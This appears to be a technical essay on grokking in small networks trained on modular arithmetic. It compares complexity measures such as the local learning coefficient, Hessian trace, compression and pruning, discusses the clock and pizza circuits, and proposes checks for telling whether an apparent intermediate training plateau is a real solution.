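We can reproduce this with two weights and the loss ½(h₁w₁² + h₂w₂²), where h₁ and h₂ are the curvatures. The trace is h₁ + h₂. Each positive curvature adds ½ to the LLC, however large it is. The last column uses the bowl formula with nβ = 30 and γ = 5.

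| h₁ | h₂ | Hessian trace | True λ | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | ½ | 0.48 |

Between the first and last rows, one direction becomes steeper and the other becomes flat. The trace rises because the steeper direction gains more curvature than the flat one loses. The LLC falls because only one direction still affects the loss. With both weights between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below 0.0001 is about 40 times as large in the last row as in the first, even though the average curvature is higher.

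Cullen and colleagues interpret their curves this way, and suggest that the directions that still matter become sharper as the network gets simpler. The middle row is a reason for some caution, because λ̂ has almost finished falling there although the true LLC hasn't changed.

The late divergence between λ̂ and the trace still suggests that λ̂ measured more than average curvature. When sampling chains are too short, λ̂ mostly measures average curvature, and Cullen and colleagues' chains were probably rather short. But if λ̂ had measured only average curvature, it should have risen with the trace at the end. The earlier agreement between λ̂ and the trace is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either the basin or the short chains.

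The divergence doesn't show that λ̂ detects anything the weight norm misses, because the weight norm could also have kept falling under weight decay. The divergence also comes after the network has generalised, so it can't reveal a solution that the network passed through before then.

Computing the curve at these settings also takes a lot of computation. Three chains of 700 steps at each of about 1,000 checkpoints come to about 2.1 million sampler steps for one run, compared with about 900,000 steps to train the network.

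### Compressing and pruning the network

Another way to measure a network's complexity is by the size of the smallest file that could hold it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* bases its measure on lossy compression and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. Lossy compression can also discard details of the weights that hardly affect the result. The complexity of regularised networks rises as they memorise and falls when they generalise.

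This has the same shape as the LLC curve, and the volume law may explain why. Describing weights accurately enough to keep the excess loss below a tolerance ε takes about log₂(1/V(ε)) bits, or roughly λ log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. The compressed size measures the number of bits at one tolerance, while the LLC measures how much that number grows each time we halve the tolerance. The two should often rise and fall together, but they can disagree because the constant may change during training and a practical compressor won't find the shortest description.

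A comparison with pruning is less encouraging. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found no relationship between the LLC estimate and compressibility across finished networks trained on addition modulo 113. To measure compressibility, they deleted the smallest weights in each layer and tracked test accuracy as they removed more. The score is 1/(1 − a), where a is the area under this accuracy curve. A network that keeps perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights are gone and then drops to zero has a = 0.8 and a score of 5.

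One possible reason is that pruning tests each weight separately, whereas the LLC also accounts for combinations of weights. Suppose a network computes (w₁ + w₂)x with both weights equal to 3. Only the sum affects the output, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights. But deleting either weight halves the output, so neither can be pruned. Poor sampler settings could also hide a real relationship.

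During grokking, compressibility peaked briefly right after the long plateau in test accuracy. It is the only general-purpose measure here with a distinct feature between the two end states. But that feature is a spike rather than a plateau, and Manning-Coe and colleagues don't identify a separate computation at those checkpoints. An LLC curve for the same run could show whether λ̂ changes there too.

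### Measures that need to know the algorithm

The Fourier measures are the most informative about the wait, because Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded loss changed while the ordinary losses were flat. But we can't calculate them without knowing the finished network's key frequencies.

Two Fourier measures don't need a list of frequencies, although we still have to know in advance that frequencies matter. Manning-Coe and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio, which measures how concentrated a neuron's weights are on a few frequencies. It is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and ½ if only a sine and a cosine coefficient are nonzero and they are equal in size. Their grokked networks averaged 0.43, and networks that had generalised without a long delay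 averaged 0.53. Using the other measure, Truong and colleagues found that the embedding became more concentrated in frequency while the norm was falling.

Without such knowledge, a flat curve is hard to interpret. Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained a network to classify 16 × 16 grids of magnetic spins as ordered or disordered. They knew that the finished network relied on the grid's energy, but found no sign of development before the network generalised. Either nothing relevant was changing, or they were measuring the wrong thing.

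The LLC could be most useful on this kind of task, because we can estimate it without knowing the algorithm. To test its usefulness, we could first plot λ̂ and restricted loss for the same modular-addition run. If λ̂ began to fall while the circuit was forming and the test loss was still flat, it would be an early sign of generalisation that requires only the training data. In Cullen and colleagues' averaged curves, however, λ̂ falls mainly while validation accuracy is already rising.

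| Measure | What it needs | Cost per checkpoint | Behaviour during grokking | Intermediate solution found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate | Training data and sampler settings | About 2,100 sampler steps for Cullen and colleagues | Peaks, then falls | No |
| Weight norm | Only the weights | Negligible | Usually peaks, then falls, but can rise | No |
| Hessian trace | Training data | 100 products with the Hessian for Cullen and colleagues | Peaks and falls, then rises late | No |
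| Compressed size | The weights and a tolerance for error | Compression and checks of the loss | Rises, then falls | None reported |
| Pruning score | Test data | One accuracy test per pruning level | Brief peak just after the plateau | No, only a spike |
| Restricted and excluded loss | Data and the known key frequencies | Low once the algorithm is known | Change while the ordinary losses are flat | No, a changing mixture of the end solutions |

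## Could distinct solutions pass without a mark on the curve?

A network could probably switch from one solution to another without visibly changing the LLC curve. Networks can learn to add modulo p in at least two ways, and these may well have similar LLCs, although apparently nobody has compared them. The curve can also show a step while the network keeps using the same solution.

### Clocks and pizzas

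In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and examined how the finished networks worked. Their standard one-layer transformer used what they call the clock, the Fourier circuit that Nanda and colleagues had found. When they fixed the attention at a constant value, the network learned a different circuit, which they call the pizza.

Both circuits place the numbers on a circle. The clock then multiplies the coordinates of a and b to get the summed angle, whereas the pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. On a twelve-hour clock face, 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 12 + 5 all make 5, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. It can do this without multiplication by using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

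With w = 2πk/p, the two circuits give a possible answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, which is zero when a and b are opposite each other. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network reached 100%.

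The two circuits may have similar LLCs. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's count, a circle's complexity comes from placing each number on it and reading off each answer, and both circuits do that. They differ in the layers between those two steps, whose size doesn't grow with p. If a network switched from one circuit to the other during training, the LLC curve might hardly change.

But there is also reason to expect a higher LLC for pizza networks. A clock network can find the right answer from any one of its circles, so most of them are spare. Each circle in a pizza network handles some pairs poorly and the other circles compensate, so damaging one should raise the loss on some pairs. We could settle this by comparing λ̂ in clock and pizza networks whose settings are identical except for the starting weights, since small changes to those weights can affect which circuit a network learns.

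Two other measurements do tell the circuits apart:

- Gradient symmetry compares how the output responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses are almost identical in a pizza network (99.4% similarity) but not in a clock network (33.4%).
- Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, and Zhong and colleagues take 0.4 as the rough dividing line.

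Networks can also combine the two circuits, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. Many networks use neither circuit, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks for later. So there may be other solutions that nobody would recognise on an LLC curve.

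Solutions that differ only in their number of circuits are even harder to distinguish, because λ̂ was almost the same for four circuits as for seven in Panickssery and Vaintrob's runs. A Fourier transform of the embedding at each checkpoint would be a better way to count circuits as a network adds them one by one.

### One algorithm or two?

Whether the curve fails to show distinct solutions depends on what counts as "distinct". In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza solutions are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

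The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both.

A neuron can pick out such a group. Modulo 66, a neuron tuned to frequency 11 responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, because six steps make exactly one turn of the circle. Modulo 67, which is prime, six steps fall just short of a full turn, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to such groups, and the correct sum gets the highest score when the contributions from all the frequencies are added.

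They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random, and we want the correct answer to lead every other answer by at least a fraction δ of the top score, with probability ρ. It is enough that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a lead of 10% with 90% probability, six frequencies are enough at n = 113, close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' main network. At n = 1,130, eight are enough.

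McCracken and colleagues studied transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. When they replaced each neuron's activity with a fitted sine wave, the networks kept their accuracy over a wide range of settings. This is good evidence that the neurons share a common description, but it doesn't make the circuits interchangeable, because that description leaves out the pizza algorithm's difficulty with opposite numbers. It also doesn't show that the circuits' LLCs are equal, because the LLC depends on how the weights produce the output.

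We therefore have to choose a level of description before looking at the curve. We can count two circuits as distinct if the same intervention makes them fail in different ways. Clocks and pizzas are distinct by this rule, because a single pizza circle fails on opposite numbers and a single clock circle doesn't. A clock network with four circles and one with seven would count as the same solution.

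The choice also matters for permutations, the task with the best-documented candidate for an intermediate solution. McCracken and colleagues cite later work by Stander and colleagues, who found coset-based circuits in networks trained on permutations, contrary to Chughtai and colleagues' account of the finished algorithm. A network that has learned only the sign, the candidate intermediate solution, has learned a partial rule on either account, since the even and odd permutations are two cosets.

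### Steps without a new solution

A network can reorganise considerably without changing its algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They compared learning rules, each combining an optimiser with a method for determining how each neuron should change. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, but the number of neurons involved varied.

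They measured this number from the size a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective neurons = (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

If half the neurons have equal outgoing weights and the others have none, the effective number of neurons is half the layer. The usual training rule, backpropagation with the Adam optimiser, gave about 154 effective neurons. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every first-layer neuron received an equally strong signal, the number rose to 254, and test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. Intermediate rescaling gave intermediate circuit sizes, so the finished circuits form a continuous range.

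Sager and colleagues could also change the size of a finished circuit. When they switched an already grokked network to the rescaled rule, the number of effective neurons rose from 154 to more than 243 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. They didn't estimate the LLC, but it might well change after the switch, since many more neurons affect the output. If it did, the curve would show a clear step between two solutions that use the same algorithm.

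This matters for ordinary grokking too. With the usual rule, almost all the neurons were in use when the network first fitted its training pairs. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective number had fallen to about 60–65% of the layer, and it changed little afterwards. So the circuit shrinks while the network generalises, and either change could cause a fall in λ̂. The rescaled rule lets us separate them, because those networks also grok but end with nearly every neuron in use. If λ̂ falls just as far in them, the smaller circuit isn't the cause.

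Cleanup under weight decay can produce a similar false stage. We can check for this by taking a checkpoint from before the step and zeroing the weights that are about to disappear. If the outputs stay the same and λ̂ drops to its later level, the step was only cleanup. If the outputs change, they still depended on those weights. We can also fit a formula to the output scores. For single circles of their pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. If the same formula fits equally well before and after a step, the algorithm probably hasn't changed.

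Loss spikes are easier to recognise because the training loss also jumps, and λ̂ should return to its old level after the spike. Occasionally a spike may push the network into a different solution. If it does, both λ̂ and the circuit should differ between checkpoints taken before and after the spike, while the loss is steady.

To check for sampler artefacts, we can vary the sampler's settings. We can also double the incoming weights of some ReLU neurons and halve their outgoing weights, which doesn't change the true LLC. If this rescaling changes λ̂ by as much as the step on the curve, the step could come from the sampler.

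### What other methods find during the wait

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the best case for discrete states in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They repeated Nanda and colleagues' addition experiment with 40 random seeds and recorded 14 statistics of the weights, such as norms and variances, throughout training. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how likely a run is to move from each state to the others.

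The model had six states. All runs began in state 1, which includes memorisation, and reached low loss in state 3. The fastest of three featured routes went straight from state 1 to state 3, another passed through state 2, and the slowest passed through states 5 and 2. Hu and colleagues call states 2 and 5 detours, because some runs skip them and runs that spend longer in them generalise later. When they added layer normalisation and reduced the batch size, the network learned about 30 times faster and the detours disappeared.

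These states may not be separate solutions. A hidden Markov model divides any run into discrete states, even if the run changes smoothly. Hu and colleagues describe the training of an image classifier on CIFAR-100 as smooth, yet the model still divided it into a chain of states. The states also come from statistics of the weights, and nobody has identified a circuit for any of them. The weight norm dropped by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast route, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower ones, so the slower routes could simply be runs whose norm shrank too little or too much.

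The time spent in each state predicted the time of generalisation very well (R² = 0.977), but the prediction uses the whole run, and a network that generalises late will almost inevitably have spent longer in the early states. Estimating the LLC in these runs would be a better test. If a detour is a distinct solution, runs that take it should have an LLC plateau that the others lack.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found gradual change instead. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had fixed before starting these runs. Throughout the window, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

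Two measures were used to track the hidden layer. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variation in the layer's activity that depends only on a + b. It rose steadily from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even an ideal network with square activations would reach only 0.4. The second measure uses a new output layer, fitted to the hidden activity on the training pairs alone and tested on the held-out pairs. This new layer reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500, while the network itself reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

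For at least 3,000 updates, then, the hidden layer contained enough information to generalise, but the network's own output layer wasn't using it well. The two layers did differ, but this needn't mean there was a separate solution, since the features were changing the whole time. The refitted layer's lead over the network also depends on the refitting method. In a one-layer transformer, the refitted layer lagged behind the network. It took the lead only when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted it to the eight strongest frequencies, and the network's own output did about as well under the same restriction. The restriction seems to work by removing memorised answers, which suggests a mixture of the two end solutions.

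The training loss in the one-layer experiment was flat at about 1.5. The optimiser takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, and weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero. A flat loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint is near a minimum, and LLC estimates there could suffer from the sliding error.

Zhong and colleagues suggest a different kind of intermediate state. Each circle in their pizza network had a companion with twice the frequency, which places numbers that are nearly opposite on the original circle close together. The companions could make up for the main circles' weak spots, but they contributed little in the finished network and gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network builds the companions early and that weight decay later prunes them. They inferred this from finished networks, so we would have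 to remove the companions at earlier checkpoints to see whether the network ever relied on them.

### Transition or smooth crossover?

We can't tell from one network size whether an abrupt change is a true transition. In physics, a true transition sharpens without limit as the system grows, while a smooth crossover always keeps a certain width. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to modular addition, using the modulus p as the size.

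They kept the transformer the same and trained it at 13 primes from 53 to 251, with ten training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination. A second set used six primes from 149 to 397 and fractions from 36% to 46%. Their observable, the head–tail contrast, measures how concentrated the hidden activity is on held-out pairs:

m = ln(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others)

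If the five strongest directions account for half of the variance, m is 0, and if they account for 90%, m is about 2.2. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the end of each run.

1. Do all sizes change at the same training fraction? For each prime, they calculated U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets mean an average over seeds. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed near 39% in the first set and near 42% in the second.
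2. Does the variation between seeds keep growing? At a true transition its peak should grow as a power of p, and in a crossover it should level off. The power law fitted better in both sets, with differences of 11.4 and 16.8 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence.

Bi and colleagues conclude that a smooth crossover is unlikely, but they couldn't determine whether the transition is continuous or a sudden jump between two coexisting states. At the two largest primes, U became negative, which suggests a jump, but the seeds didn't split into two groups.

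The stronger score rests on only six primes, and they tested only one formula for a crossover. They treat m as always positive, but it is negative whenever the five strongest directions hold less than half of the variance. If the average of m passes through zero, U dips there even without a transition. The runs also lasted at most 40,000 steps. Since networks take much longer to grok with less data, the boundary near 40% may partly reflect which runs had enough time to grok.

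The study's main limitation for detecting hidden stages is that it compares the ends of runs with different amounts of data. A sharp boundary there doesn't show that a single run changes sharply, or how many changes it contains. But we can apply the same idea to time. Suppose λ̂ takes 2,000 epochs to fall at both a small prime and a large one, after waits of 10,000 and 40,000 epochs respectively. The fall has shrunk from 20% of the wait to 5%, as we would expect of a true transition. If it stayed at 20%, it would look more like a crossover.

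### How to test a candidate plateau

Nobody seems to have put an intermediate plateau on a grokking curve through all the necessary checks. They could go in this order, with the cheaper ones first:

1. **Plot single seeds.** Use pilot runs to decide how flat and how long a plateau must be, then look for it in about 20 new runs without smoothing or averaging. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's window, fixed in advance, is a good model.
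2. **Vary the sampler.** The plateau should survive the usual sweep over sampler settings, and also the rescaling of neurons.
3. **Compare it with mixtures of the end solutions.** Take the weights w_mem from just after memorisation and w_gen from the end of the same run, and estimate the LLC at points (1 − t)w_mem + t w_gen for t between 0 and 1. If one of these points matches the plateau in λ̂, loss and outputs, the plateau is probably a mixture.
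4. **Identify the circuit.** Use the Fourier transform, gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance to propose how the network computes its output at the plateau, then test the proposal by deletion, as Nanda and colleagues did for the finished network.
5. **Repeat it over seeds and sizes.** The same circuit should appear at a similar height in nearly every seed. If all 20 runs show it, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of such runs would. At other primes, the height should follow a regular pattern, such as growth with p for rules or p² for memorised answers.

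The third step needs care because a straight line between two good solutions can pass through bad ones. For example, the two-weight network w₁w₂x computes 6x with weights (1, 6) or (2, 3), but halfway between them it computes 6.75x. If the loss rises along the line, λ̂ measured there means little. We can then mix the outputs of the two end networks instead and check how closely any mixture matches the network's output at the plateau. A network that has learned only the sign of a permutation should not match any such mixture, because mixing in the full rule always adds the rest of the answer along with the sign.

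The fourth step should include a separate test on held-out pairs whose mirror image is also held out, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did for their transformers. A network that has memorised 30% of the table and learned that order doesn't matter can answer about 30% of the held-out pairs. Test accuracy could then hold steady, and perhaps λ̂ too, while the network is still memorising.

We should test the whole procedure on cases where we know the answer before trusting it. It should detect the period when a network has learned only the sign of a permutation, if that period lasts long enough. It should also reject any step that appears when Sager and colleagues' networks spread the same algorithm over more neurons.
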